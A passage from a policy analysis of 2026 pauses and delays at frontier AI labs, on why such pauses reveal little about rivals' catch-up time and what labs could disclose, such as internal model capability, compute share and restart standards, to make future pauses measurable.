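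Catch-up time could be measured directly only if a leader stopped all its capability research until a rival reached its level. No leader did this in 2026. The table includes an involuntary stop. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

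| Measure | Length | Capability research meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 19 days | Continued |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and other research continued |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Training of the most capable models stopped |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Continued apart from one run, with fewer staff |
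| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new model | Continues with earlier models |

OpenAI's September pause comes closest to a full pause, but at 11 days it was far too short for a rival three months behind to catch up. Even if OpenAI had stopped all capability research, a rival repeating its path at the same speed would have closed only about an eighth of that gap, or at most 11 days. Epoch AI's revision of old benchmark scores changed the estimate of China's lag by about ten times as many days.

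Public rankings would also show the effect late, because they depend on release dates. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and releases each one two months after finishing it. If it finishes one on 1 March and then stops all work for two months, that model still comes out on 1 May as planned. Outsiders notice nothing until 1 July, when the next release fails to appear, and by then the company has been back at work for two months.

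Altman made much the same point in August, when he said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Likewise, anything a rival released during OpenAI's 11-day pause almost certainly came from work done before the pause. Such a release could change the ranking without showing how fast the rival was closing the gap.

By contrast, the forced withdrawal removed Anthropic's best public models for 19 days, so a ranking of available models would have shown the company falling behind while its research continued. The withdrawal may have held back rivals that were distilling those models, but it gave them no extra time to catch up with Anthropic's internal work. OpenAI likewise looked weaker than it was when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

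Even a visible change in the gap could have several causes. If Anthropic gained on OpenAI between August and October, OpenAI's pauses could explain it, but so could Anthropic's own acceleration. It's also uncertain which company was ahead. If OpenAI was behind, its pauses don't show how long a leader can stop.

### What a company would need to disclose

More pauses may follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. A company could make the next pause much more informative by recording a few facts about it.

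The most useful fact for measuring catch-up time is how capable the pausing company's best internal model is on the day it stops. Suppose a company stops on 1 March with a model that scores 170 on a public index, and a rival's model first reaches that score on 1 August. The rival's catch-up time is five months. If the company restarts on 1 April, the five-month figure is still useful, but the rival has had four months to learn from the company's new work, so it might have needed longer if the pause had continued. The rival's internal models matter too, since one may have reached the same score weeks before the rival released anything.

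Outsiders would also need to know how much a pause actually slowed capability research, and the share of compute that research uses would be a good guide. In Larsen and Dean's example, that share starts at 64%. If it fell to 50%, the square-root rule implies that research would continue at 88% of its earlier speed.

A company could show that a delay is real by giving its training schedule to an outside evaluator in advance. Anthropic's published dates, "November to January" and "at least six weeks", are consistent with any delay from six to 13 weeks. If an evaluator had recorded the planned start date beforehand, they could narrow that range and check whether the company would otherwise have been training.

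Finally, the company would have to say what safety work it finished and what standard it had to meet before restarting. OpenAI said it would resume in September only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied, so each company judges its own readiness. Independent checks can also lag behind. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

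A company has good reason to withhold all this during a pause, because rivals would learn what level to aim for and roughly how long they had. Evaluators working inside the company could collect the facts and release them afterwards. In the September essay, Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators of this kind. They could measure one company's pause well, but they would need similar access to its rivals to learn when the first rival caught up.
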